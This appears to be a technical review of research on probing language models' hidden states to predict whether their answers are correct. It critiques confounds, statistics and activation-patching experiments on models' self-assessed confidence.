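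When answers were graded by keyword overlap with the right conclusion, the visible features scored 0.870 in transfer tests and the probe scored 0.856. When two strong language models graded the answers instead, the share counted as fully correct fell from 15.7 to 5.5 percent, and the visible features clearly outperformed the probe. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the visible features scored 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, while the probe scored 0.818 and 0.837. Combining the visible features with the probe didn't help.

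The keyword labels had created a false signal. Longer and more complete answers contain more keywords, so any hidden state that reflects the form of the answer will predict the label, even on new problems. A transfer test therefore does not rule out this error. The visible features predicted the better labels so well because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions.

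The researchers acknowledge that the hidden states may still have encoded a judgment of correctness, but an experiment of this kind can't establish that, so they moved on to a task with only "yes" and "no" as answers. Short trivia answers are a less extreme case, since "The Vedas" and "The Puranas" look much alike, but length can matter even there. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer and that length alone often matched more elaborate methods of detecting errors. For longer reasoning, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a simple rule based on length beat both hidden-state probes in all 20 runs of one comparison.

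Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, measured how much of a probe's score depends on the answer alone. They studied systems that answer from retrieved documents, where the probe should detect whether the documents support the answer. On questions about long financial documents, the probe scored 0.97 on a measure similar to AUROC. When the model processed only the answer, without the question or the documents, a probe on its states still achieved 80.6 percent of the original probe's improvement over the baseline. On TruthfulQA, a set of short answers written by people, the answer alone was much less informative. How much a probe can rely on the answer alone therefore depends heavily on how the right and wrong answers were produced, so each dataset needs its own check.

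### Probing one model to predict another

If a probe detects only that a question is easy or its subject famous, a probe on another model's hidden states should predict correctness just as well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) use this idea to test for what they call *privileged knowledge*, meaning information about whether a model will answer correctly that is available only from its own states. For example, to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B will answer correctly, they train one linear probe on Llama's hidden state at the end of the question and another on Gemma-2-9B's hidden state after it has processed the same question. Both probes are trained on labels for whether Llama's answers were correct.

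On the full test sets, the model's own states had no consistent advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of maths problems. If Gemma's states contain information about Gemma's chances of success, that information will usually predict Llama's success too, and can hide any extra information in Llama's own states. The researchers therefore also scored the same probes on only those questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, information that correctly predicts Gemma's result gives the wrong prediction for Llama. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because each label would be the opposite of Gemma's result, and a probe could learn to predict Gemma's result and reverse it.

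The next table shows how much better the model's own states did on these questions than the best other model's, measured as the difference in AUROC at the best layer. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences. The first three datasets test factual knowledge and the last two test mathematics.

| Model predicted | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Mintaka | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.081* | +0.035* | +0.056* | +0.005 | −0.145 |
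| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.030* | +0.042* | +0.065* | −0.007 | −0.090 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.039* | +0.031* | +0.033 | +0.011 | −0.096 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +0.012 | +0.045* | +0.005 | +0.001 | +0.015 |

The factual advantage is real but small, never exceeding 0.034 when averaged over layers. The paper's headline figure of about 5 percent is larger only because it is the gain as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score. The absolute scores are also low. The largest gain in the table is for Gemma on TriviaQA, where the published figures work out at about 0.56 for Gemma's own states and 0.48 for the best other model's. Part of that difference may come from the other model's states misleading the probe, so it isn't a clean measure of how much Gemma's states contain about Gemma.

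On factual questions, the advantage is close to zero in the early layers and becomes reliable from about layer 10 to 15. This would make sense if the advantage reflects whether that particular model has recalled the fact. There is no sign of an advantage in mathematics, perhaps because difficulty there lies mostly in the structure of the problem, which any of the models can represent. However, GSM1K is a small dataset, with only about 140 to 220 disagreements for each pair of the three smaller models.

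Ashuach and colleagues also reduced each question to its names and nouns, written as "This text discusses" followed by a list. Probes on the model's states for these texts kept 75 percent of their advantage over guessing on TriviaQA, 73.5 percent on HotpotQA and 53.7 percent on Mintaka. On trivia, a question-only probe therefore seems to detect mostly how familiar the model is with the things the question mentions. Familiarity is a good basis for predicting whether the model will answer correctly, and people use it too.

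### Comparing answers to the same question

Another way to rule out difficulty is to hold the question fixed. Suppose a probe's score for answer $a$ to question $x$ is the sum of a part $f(x)$ that depends only on the question and a part $g(x,a)$ that also depends on the answer. For two sampled answers to the same question,

$$s(x,a_1) - s(x,a_2) = g(x,a_1) - g(x,a_2)$$

and $f(x)$ cancels, along with difficulty, topic, prompt length and the forecast, which is why even a perfect forecast scores only 0.5 here. A probe that does better has found something about the particular answer. This need not be a verdict, since the answer's length or format would survive the subtraction as well.

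Kirin applied this test while a model was still reasoning. He studied Ouro-RLTT, a *looped* model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. He gave it synthetic logic questions with the options True, False and Unknown. An earlier version of his experiment measured the hidden states just before the line headed "FINAL ANSWER". By then, the reasoning had already stated the correct conclusion in 56 percent of one set of 1,557 answers, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one.

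The new test uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excludes answers that state a conclusion within them. The probe predicts whether the eventual answer will be right with an AUROC of 0.758. The only surface features in this comparison are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, which reach an AUROC of 0.515.

Much of this lead disappears when the baseline also includes information about the question. On 1,164 further questions, Kirin added six features to the token probabilities, including prompt length and the number of proof steps. This baseline scored 0.681, and the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Combining the hidden states with the baseline scored 0.734, an improvement of 0.053 over the baseline, but the 95 percent interval for that improvement runs from −0.006 to 0.109.

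The probe's score can't depend only on the question's difficulty, though. Given two attempts at the same question, one that ended in a right answer and one in a wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher in 74 percent of 73 test pairs. Neither attempt had reached an answer when the probe scored it, so the score is closer to a forecast than a judgment of the answer. The forecast is $P(c=1 \mid x, z_{1:48})$, where $z_{1:48}$ is the first 48 tokens of the attempt's reasoning.

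The same information is largely available in the text. Kirin trained DeBERTa, a separate language model, to predict correctness from the question and the same 48 tokens, and it ranked 71.9 percent of the pairs correctly. The probe did 2.1 percentage points better, but the interval runs from −8.7 to 12.1, so either method could be considerably better than the other. Even a classifier that only counts words and short strings of letters ranked 75 percent correctly. This similar performance is unsurprising, since the hidden states are computed from the tokens, but it means the probe's success is not evidence of information that only the model has.

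Timing may explain what the probe and the text readers pick up. In 78 percent of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76 percent of those pairs correctly but only 52 percent of the others, which is about chance. It may be detecting that the model will answer early. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so this explanation is tentative and needs a new test.

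The comparison within questions has so far worked on only one kind of task and one version of the model. A related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, scored 57 percent on the logic questions, and Ouro-RLTT scored 53 percent on GSM8K. Both intervals include chance. The method needs questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, which are rare when the model is good. Out of 2,000 GSM8K problems with four sampled answers each, only 93 yielded a usable pair.

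## Whether the signal is stronger before or after the answer

Several groups have trained one probe before a model's answer and another during or after it, and they disagree about which predicts correctness better. *Before the First Token* (Roy, Misra et al., 2026), the original version of *Detection Without Correction*, reported that the signal is strongest before the first word in some models. Probes scored higher at the end of the answer in *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee et al., 2026) and, in most cases, in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026). *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) found that the signal grew as a model reasoned towards an answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok et al., 2026) found almost no change after one token in models trained to follow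 instructions.

The table compares their measurements. Scores are AUROCs, except for those from Zhang and colleagues, which are the percentage of predictions that were right. Rows that cover several models show averages.

| Study | Model | Task | Positions compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | TriviaQA | end of prompt; fourth answer token | 0.619 | 0.633 |
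| | Pythia-160M | same | same | 0.481 | 0.551 |
| | Pythia-410M | same | same | 0.631 | 0.647 |
| | Pythia-1.4B | same | same | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| | GPT-2 XL | same | same | 0.658 | 0.592 |
| | Pythia-6.9B | same | same | 0.603 | 0.604 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | same | same | 0.630 | 0.601 |
| Yeom and colleagues | four Qwen3.5 models, instruction-tuned | multiple choice | end of prompt; first generated token | 0.747 | 0.751 |
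| | four Qwen3.5 models, base | same | same | 0.722 | 0.752 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | five models | SQuAD | all prompt tokens; all answer tokens | 0.780 | 0.823 |
| | same five | Natural Questions | same | 0.729 | 0.733 |
| | same five | HotpotQA | same | 0.650 | 0.715 |
| | three models | RAGTruth (long answers) | same | 0.629 | 0.607 |
| Alkiek and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 4B, unmodified | MedQA, short reasoning | end of prompt; last answer token | 0.594 | 0.716 |
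| | same | MedQA, long reasoning | same | 0.572 | 0.812 |
| | same | BBH, short reasoning | same | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| | Qwen 3.5 4B, fine-tuned | MedQA, both modes | same | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| | same | BBH, both modes | same | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH | a tenth of the way to an intermediate answer; best position, near the answer | 65% | 79% |

Rises outnumber falls, and the three largest falls come from Roy and colleagues, who used only 500 questions.

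### The fall in Roy and colleagues' measurements

Roy and colleagues tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Two are versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and four belong to Pythia, a family of open research models. These six are *base* models, trained only to continue text. The seventh, Qwen2.5-7B, also had *instruction tuning*, further training in how to respond to requests. The models answered 500 TriviaQA questions under greedy decoding, and got between 9 percent (Pythia-160M) and 61 percent (Qwen) right. The researchers recorded hidden states at the last token of the prompt (position 0) and the first four generated tokens (positions 1 to 4).

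The score fell from 0.66 to 0.58 in Pythia-1.4B, by 0.066 in GPT-2 XL, and by 0.029 in Qwen. It stayed flat in Pythia-6.9B and rose a little in the three smallest models. Within the Pythia family, the best position moved from 4 to 2 to 0 as model size increased from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model didn't follow this trend. The limits of a linear probe don't seem to explain the pattern, since a small neural network showed the same pattern and scored only about one point higher.

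In the original version, Roy and colleagues used these numbers to propose a theory they called pre-commitment encoding. According to the theory, whether a large enough model will recall a fact or make one up is determined while it processes the prompt, and the signal of that outcome fades as it generates text. They also concluded that a model of about 7 billion parameters needs instruction tuning, or something like it, to show the pattern, because Qwen showed it and Pythia-6.9B didn't.

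The revised version reports the same AUROCs but presents a much more cautious interpretation of them. Qwen and Pythia-6.9B also differ in architecture and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. A proper test would compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, which Roy and colleagues acknowledge they didn't do.

They had also described their probes as modestly better than the model's *output confidence*, a score based on the probabilities it gives to the tokens it writes. In the revised version, output confidence does better than the probes in every model above 410 million parameters. For Pythia-6.9B, output confidence scores 0.761. Its lead over the probe is 0.157 in the paper's text but 0.101 in the results table. The probe's main remaining advantage is that it's available before the model writes anything.

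The model computes its first token's probability from the top hidden state at position 0, so before the model answers, that state already contains at least part of the information about correctness in its output confidence. A linear probe that scores 0.60 at that position probably misses some of this information.

In both versions, Roy and colleagues report a steering experiment that tested whether wrong answers would become right. They added the probe's direction to the hidden state at position 0, at strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became right in any of the seven models. The original version presents this as confirmation that the signal accompanies errors but does not cause them. The revised version limits the conclusion to this kind of steering at one position and leaves open whether other interventions would work.

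The narrower reading is better, because a model could use a forecast of its own correctness even if steering that forecast doesn't make its answers more accurate. Suppose a model has never learned what the four holy books of Hinduism are called. Pushing its hidden state towards "I will get this right" doesn't supply the word "Vedas", even if the model uses that part of its state for something, such as deciding whether to hedge. Measuring whether steering changes hedging or refusal would be a fairer test of whether the model uses a forecast.

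### How far to trust the fall

Testing seven models gives seven chances of a fluke. To allow for this, the Holm correction first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, here about 0.007. If that p-value is too large, no model passes. The smallest is Pythia-1.4B's, at 0.012, so it fails the correction, although Roy and colleagues say it survives. Even if no model's score truly changed, seven independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.012 or lower about 8 percent of the time, since $1 - 0.988^7 \approx 0.08$.

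The p-values are probably too small. Roy and colleagues use cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a probe on most of the questions and tests it on the rest. They compare the two positions in each round and run a t-test on the differences. The test assumes the differences are independent, but the rounds share most of their training questions.

A rough check is to ask how much an AUROC would vary with a new set of questions. With $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones, a standard approximation for the standard error is

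$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_0-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

where $A$ is the AUROC. For $A = 0.65$ and 250 answers of each kind, this is about 0.024. The real samples were less balanced. Pythia-1.4B got only 28 percent right, which raises its standard error to nearly 0.03. The two positions use the same questions, so some of this error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Still, Qwen's fall of 0.029 is hardly larger than the uncertainty in either of its scores. The fall in Pythia-1.4B is more convincing, but it is one model out of seven.

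The original version is also inconsistent about the size of that fall. It gives a 95 percent interval of 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points for Pythia-1.4B with 500 questions, which excludes its main result of 8.3 points. A second interval supposedly uses 1,500 questions, although the study had only 552. The revised version replaces this check with subsamples of 100, 250 and 500 questions.

The claim that the smallest models have no signal is even weaker. Roy and colleagues support it with p-values above 0.59, but those test whether the score changes between positions, not whether it beats chance. GPT-2 Small scored 0.619 at position 0. It got about 60 questions right, so a score from guessing would have a standard error of about 0.04, which puts 0.619 roughly three standard errors above 0.5. Choosing the best layer may have raised the score somewhat.

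Pythia-410M scored slightly higher than Qwen at position 0, but oddly, its best layer was the embedding layer, where the vector depends only on the token itself. If every prompt ended in the same token, this vector would be the same for every question and no probe could do better than guessing. Either the prompts ended in different tokens or something went wrong in recording the states. Roy and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves.

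Position 4 also falls at different points relative to the answer. The reply "The Vedas" is three tokens long and the fourth generated token is the line break, so position 4 is the post-answer position. Roy and colleagues note that many of their answers were one or two tokens long. For those, position 4 falls in whatever the model wrote after the answer, which for a base model could be the start of another question. For a long title, it falls in the middle of the answer. An average over all these cases therefore doesn't isolate the signal before the answer or the signal after it.

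The later states may also be harder for a probe to learn from. Prompts in such experiments usually end in the same few characters, so the current token at position 0 is the same or nearly the same for every question. At position 4 it could be almost anything, and much of the information in a hidden state is about the current token. The probe therefore has to find the signal among more irrelevant variation, still with only 500 questions. Alkiek and colleagues trained their medical probes on 10,178 questions, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev used at least 6,000 for each of their three main datasets. Neither group found a general decline. Repeating the Pythia-1.4B measurement with several thousand questions would take little compute and show whether the fall depends on the small sample.

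### Higher scores after the answer

HARISSA is a system for running a small model on a laptop or local server. A probe at the end of the prompt estimates whether a given way of answering will succeed, and another at the end of the answer estimates whether it did. Depending on the scores, the system accepts the answer, tries again with more reasoning or a larger model, or passes the question to a person.

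Alkiek and colleagues' main scores are 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and 0.81 before and 0.92 after on BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles. These scores come from a model they had fine-tuned to make its own correctness easier to read at both positions. On MedQA, the fine-tuning raised the post-answer score by about 0.12 when the model answered in its short mode, and the pre-answer score by about 0.04. It hardly affected how many questions the model got right.

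The unmodified model is more relevant to ordinary generation. In the short mode, its score still rose on MedQA, from 0.594 to 0.716. With more than 1,200 test questions, this increase is well beyond sampling error. On BBH, the score rose only from 0.735 to 0.752, an increase smaller than the standard error of either score.

The "answer" is much longer here than in a trivia experiment. Even in the short mode, the model is prompted to write an explanation before the final letter, and its MedQA responses averaged 565 tokens, compared with 4,723 in the long mode. By the last token the model has done much more work on the question, and the text may contain hesitation or a contradiction that could not have been foreseen. The model also sampled its tokens, which limits how well even a perfect forecast can score, as the earlier AUROC example showed. Some of the rise would therefore occur in any model,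 whatever happened to its forecast.

A classifier given only the question's text helps explain the difference between the two tasks. On BBH it scored 0.71 for the short mode, nearly as well as the pre-answer probe, so the wording alone shows which puzzles are hard. On MedQA it scored 0.54. Success there seems to depend more on whether the model has learned a particular fact and applies it correctly, and the written response gives the probe new information about that.

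This difference affected how the system used its probes. On a single device, tuning set the threshold for skipping the short mode to zero on all three tasks, so the system ignored the forecast and always checked a finished answer. On a server with four model sizes, the forecast was more useful because it could rule out the smallest model without running it. Without the forecast, accuracy on MedQA was 6.3 points lower at similar speed.

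Miftakhova and Zaytsev look at more than one position. Instead of using only the last token, their probe learns a vector $q$ that decides how much weight each token's hidden state gets:

$$\hat h = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q^{\top}h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q^{\top}h_k)}$$

The index $j$ runs over the prompt tokens before the answer and over the answer tokens afterwards. The probe is trained on *soft targets*, where the target for each question is the share of ten sampled answers that were wrong. A question that the model gets wrong three times in ten has a target of 0.3, whereas a single greedy answer would make it 0 or 1. Soft targets suit a forecast, and before the answer they usually gave better results than the single label.

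Averaged over five models, the post-answer probe's AUROC was higher than the pre-answer probe's by 0.043 on SQuAD, 0.004 on Natural Questions and 0.065 on HotpotQA. Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that the gap widens as answers get longer and need more reasoning. Their evidence about length is poor, because all three datasets ask for short answers, and HotpotQA differs from the other two in that its questions require combining several facts. On RAGTruth, which has long answers, AUROC was almost the same before and after the answer for two models, and fell from 0.673 to 0.604 for the third, Llama-2-13B. It also fell for Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions, from 0.815 to 0.773.

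The HotpotQA figures should be read with some caution too. Several scores are identical to a hundredth of a percentage point for probes trained on different labels, and so many matches are unlikely to occur by chance.

Their most instructive result is in an appendix, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In Qwen2.5-3B, the score of a simpler probe, which averages the hidden states of all the tokens, rose from 0.697 before the answer to 0.914 after it. But the probe that learns which tokens to weight scored 0.920 before and 0.922 after, so the information was already in the prompt's hidden states and averaging had obscured it. The same was true of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the weighted probe's score also rose, from 0.842 to 0.945, so the probe's design doesn't explain every rise.

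Zhang and colleagues measured the signal at several points in a model's reasoning. Models trained to reason at length often reach an answer, write something like "wait", and try another approach. The researchers split the text at such words, had another model extract and grade the answer in each piece, and trained a small neural network on the reasoning model's hidden states to predict the grade. The network reached an AUROC of 0.84 at the end of each piece for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on competition mathematics problems.

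They then tested how early the hidden states predict whether the next intermediate answer will be correct. Accuracy was 65 percent a tenth of the way to the answer, 69 percent halfway, and 74 percent at 95 percent of the way, compared with a best of 79 percent. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths.

So the signal is present early and gets stronger. The late jump is harder to interpret, because the last paragraph before an answer often contains most of the calculation. Once the text includes "so we need 12 times 7", using a probe to predict whether the next answer will be correct is close to checking an answer that is already there. Kirin's logic experiments had the same problem until he limited the probe to the start of the reasoning.

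### One token later

Yeom and colleagues compared the last prompt token with the first generated token on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. In four instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, the score changed by −0.011, +0.015, +0.021 and −0.005, an average of +0.005. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of around 0.015, so there is no sign of a rise or a fall.

We would expect this if the first generated token is the answer. Under greedy decoding, the last prompt token's hidden state already determines the letter, so appending the letter to the text adds no new information to the later state. In MedQA, by contrast, several hundred sampled tokens separate the two positions.

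The four base models gained 0.030 on average, nearly all of it from two of them. The 2-billion-parameter model rose from 0.691 to 0.771. Yeom and colleagues found that on short questions, this model almost always starts with a line break instead of an answer. If it did the same on multiple-choice questions, the rise happened before it had answered. Its hidden states would have become easier to read just because the model had one more position in which to process the question, not because it had judged its answer.

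The same paper contains a curve that looks like much stronger evidence of loss. Yeom and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer 500 questions in complete sentences and lined up the responses at the token where the answer begins. At each step $t$ they calculated

$$P_{\mathrm{mass}}(t; c^*) = \sum_{v \in S_{c^*}} P(v \mid Q, y_{<t})$$

where $Q$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $S_{c^*}$ is the set of tokens that can begin an accepted form of the right answer. They then used this number to separate right responses from wrong ones. The AUROC was at chance until shortly before the answer, peaked where the answer begins, and fell back to chance within a few steps. They conclude that the information about correctness is localized at that step.

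However, the measure is the probability that the *next* token begins the right answer. Suppose one response correctly reads "The books are called the Vedas" and another incorrectly reads "The books are called the Puranas". Just after "called the", the model might give "Ved" a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, which separates the responses well. One step later, the next token has to continue the word already started, so "Ved" has a probability near zero in both cases. The scores no longer separate the responses, and the AUROC drops towards 0.5.

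That drop would occur even if every later hidden state perfectly encoded whether the answer was correct, because a model rarely begins its answer twice in a row. Before the answer, while the model writes "The books are", the same measure is near zero, however well the model can predict its own correctness. The curve shows when the model is about to write the answer, not whether its hidden states keep information about correctness. The results from the researchers' own probes, which do read hidden states, barely changed over one token.

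The measure also requires knowing the right answer in advance, and at its peak it nearly restates the correctness label, because a greedy model will write "Ved" if "Ved" has most of the probability. The paper is inconsistent about the right answer's probability at that point when the response is wrong. The main text reports an average of 0.77, which would mean that the model often gives the right answer a high probability but writes another. An appendix describes the probability as near zero.

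### What a rise or fall can mean

As noted earlier, evidence from the answer can raise a probe's score even when much of the forecast is lost. Suppose the two signals are independent among right answers and among wrong ones, and that their scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. Each AUROC then corresponds to a strength $z = \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the best combination of the two has

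$$z_{\text{after}}^2 = z_{\text{forecast}}^2 + z_{\text{answer}}^2$$

For the unmodified HARISSA model on MedQA, the AUROCs of 0.594 before the answer and 0.716 after it correspond to strengths of 0.238 and 0.571. If the whole forecast remains after the answer, the evidence from the answer must have a strength of $\sqrt{0.571^2 - 0.238^2} \approx 0.519$, which is an AUROC of 0.70. If none of the forecast remains, that evidence alone must have an AUROC of 0.716. These requirements differ by less than 0.02, and no one knows independently how informative the answer is, so a rise of this size is compatible with weak consumption.

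A fall is somewhat more informative. If it is real, that kind of probe can extract less information from the newer state, although the cache may still hold the forecast. Pythia-1.4B is the best candidate for such a fall, but even there it is uncertain whether the fall is real.

To find out whether a forecast survives the answer, researchers have to use the same target before and after it. Miftakhova and Zaytsev came close to this. They trained post-answer probes on soft targets, the share of sampled answers that were wrong, but evaluated them on whether one particular answer was wrong. Evaluating the same probes on the share itself would test for the forecast more directly. The probes could still infer part of the share from the answer, because a question that the model has just answered correctly is probably one it usually answers correctly. Researchers could remove this clue by comparing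 only questions the model has just answered correctly, or only those it has just answered incorrectly. They could then test whether the post-answer hidden state still separates a question that the model gets right nine times in ten from one it gets right four times in ten.

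## How a separate judgement forms after the answer

Probe scores before and after an answer show what an outside classifier can read from the hidden states, but not how the model uses them. Two studies led by Dharshan Kumaran at Google DeepMind changed the hidden states directly and recorded how the model's assessment of its own answer changed. They are the best evidence so far that the model forms a new judgement once the answer is complete, as the transformation account requires. It is not yet known whether the model builds that judgement from its earlier forecast.

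### First-order and second-order confidence

Suppose a model has answered "The Vedas" and a user asks how confident it is. The model might report how strongly it favoured that answer while writing it. Research on human and animal decisions calls this *first-order* confidence, meaning that the same signal determines both the choice and the confidence in it. In a language model, the obvious candidate for this signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. With *second-order* confidence, a separate process evaluates the choice afterwards, using partly different information.

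Only second-order confidence can indicate that the answer is wrong. Under greedy decoding, the model picks the most probable token at each step, so a first-order signal can be weak but can't favour a different token. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues compare this to memory, where someone who can't recall what a set of four books is called may still recognise that "the Puranas" is wrong.

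The model could evaluate its answer *on demand*, working out its confidence only when someone asks. Or it could evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete and retrieve the *cached* result at later positions.

### Tracing stated confidence through the model

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues showed the 62-layer model Gemma 3 27B TriviaQA questions and its own earlier answers. The model rated each answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

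The pre-answer position here is the *answer colon*, and the post-answer position is a line break. A second colon, the *confidence colon*, comes at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its rating. The instructions about confidence come after the line break, so the model's state at the line break can't depend on them. However, the prompt opens by announcing an answer the model gave earlier, which might hint that an assessment is coming. Ordinary prompts lack this opening, so the experiment doesn't quite show that the evaluation happens in ordinary use.

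The researchers first tried steering. They averaged the hidden states of the 25 answers with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest, and added the difference to the state of a new example:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}}$$

They scaled $v$ to 3 percent of the state's usual length and set $\alpha$ to 2 or 5. Adding $v$ at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting $v$ lowered it. All 50 answers used to compute $v$ were correct, so $v$ reflects how confident the model says it is, not simply whether it is right.

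Next they used activation patching on 200 examples with high ratings. They replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other examples, and the ratings fell to the lowest step. They then copied the original state back at one position and one layer. Restoring the state at the line break recovered 24 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none. In a third experiment, they replaced the state at the line break with an average over confident and unconfident examples, which partly disrupted the ratings.

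The most telling experiment swapped the model's state at the line break between questions. A state from a low-confidence example lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Any swap also brings in information about an unrelated question, so the control swapped states between examples with similar ratings. The effect was larger than in the control, so the state carries some information about confidence that still affects the rating when moved to another question.

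In each experiment, interventions at the line break worked best in earlier layers than interventions at the confidence colon:

| Intervention | Most effective layers at the line break | Most effective layers at the confidence colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 21–25 | 30–35 |
| Restoring the original state | 25 | after 30 |
| Replacing the state with an average | 25 | after 30 |
| Swapping states between questions | 26 | later than at the line break |

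This order is consistent with the model caching an evaluation and retrieving it at the confidence colon. The same interventions had no effect at the token after the line break, even though a probe could decode stated confidence there too.

To trace how the judgement forms, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions across twelve consecutive layers. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and counted how often the digit changed. When the confidence colon could not attend to the line break, up to 21 percent of the digits changed, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Blocking its attention to the token after the line break, as a control, changed about 10 percent, and so did blocking its attention to the question and answer. When the line break could not attend to the answer, about 20 percent changed, this time around layers 22 to 28. Information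 therefore appears to pass from the answer's tokens to the line break, and from there to the confidence colon.

The line break is not the only route, though. Even at the peak, only about one digit in five changed, 11 percentage points more than in the control. With the original prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the two positions, blocking the direct connection had no effect. But preventing every later token from attending to the line break changed about 20 percent of the ratings, so the information can apparently travel through the instructions. Preventing every later token from attending to the answer changed 70 percent. When only the line break could attend to the answer, 40 percent still changed, so some information about the answer must bypass the line break.

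These tests are evidence against the confidence colon taking information directly from the question and answer. They don't rule out on-demand computation, though the paper concludes that they do. Tokens within the instructions could still do part of the evaluation after the request, and the paper acknowledges that blocking some layers can't stop information that has already passed through earlier ones.

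### What the state before the answer contributes

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the steering, patching and averaging at the answer colon, and none of them affected stated confidence more than the control did. A linear predictor using the state there explained about 20 percent of the variation in stated confidence ($R^2 \approx 0.2$), compared with about 75 percent at the line break. The top-layer state at the answer colon determines the probabilities for the first answer token, so we would expect an effect there under a first-order account.

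Token probabilities also explained little of the variation in stated confidence. Six summaries of them, such as the mean and the minimum over the answer, together accounted for 10 percent. Adding the line break's state explained another 38 percent, so the line break contains much information that the token probabilities don't. The total of 48 percent is well below the 75 percent reported for the line break alone, perhaps because the two analyses penalised large weights differently.

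It would be easy to read the drop from 0.75 to 0.2 as evidence that the model has little information about its correctness before it answers. But both figures are about stated confidence, which is a poor guide to correctness. Suppose that the ratings of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, correctness itself explains this share of the variation in the ratings:

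$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)d^2}{1+p(1-p)d^2}, \qquad d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Gemma got 77.4 percent of the questions right, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, which gives $d \approx 0.78$ and $R^2 \approx 0.10$. Knowing exactly which answers were right would explain only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. An $R^2$ of 0.2 at the answer colon is therefore compatible with either a poor or an excellent forecast of correctness.

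The failed interventions don't show that the forecast was destroyed either. They changed one position at a time, and the same information might have been available from other tokens in the question. The patching test also used scrambled answers, which are wrong however easy the question is, so a favorable forecast is no reason to rate them highly.

### Which wrong answers the model rejects

The follow-up study replaced the rating with a yes-or-no decision. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's own answer, a line break, and a request to say whether the answer was correct, in that order. Gemma classified 98 percent of its right answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones as correct.

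Kumaran and colleagues then asked what distinguishes the wrong answers that Gemma rejects from those it approves. The average probability of the answer's tokens did not separate the two groups (AUROC 0.481). Confidence that the model had stated earlier did better (0.737), and a linear probe on the line break's state at layer 30 did best (0.958). The paper gives slightly different figures elsewhere, including 0.530 for token probabilities and 0.892 for the probe, but the probe does much better than token probabilities in both sets.

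Every answer in this comparison is wrong, so the 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts whether the model will output "no", not how well it finds errors. Across all answers, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no", but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The model's decision is therefore largely predictable before the request for it appears.

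Patching showed that the line break's state can drive this decision. The researchers measured the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with $d'$, a standard measure of sensitivity:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of right answers approved}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of wrong answers approved})$$

$d'$ measures how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones, and it is zero when the model approves both equally often. On 1,000 questions, scrambling the answer's tokens reduced $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, which recovered about 74 percent of the loss. Restoring the answer's last token at layer 15 recovered all of it.

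Yet replacing the line break's state with an average had no effect on $d'$ at any layer. The last answer token seems to carry a second copy of the information. Replacing that token's state with an average at layer 27 gave a $d'$ of 0.82, and replacing the states at both positions gave 0.31. The line break is sufficient for much of the decision but not necessary.

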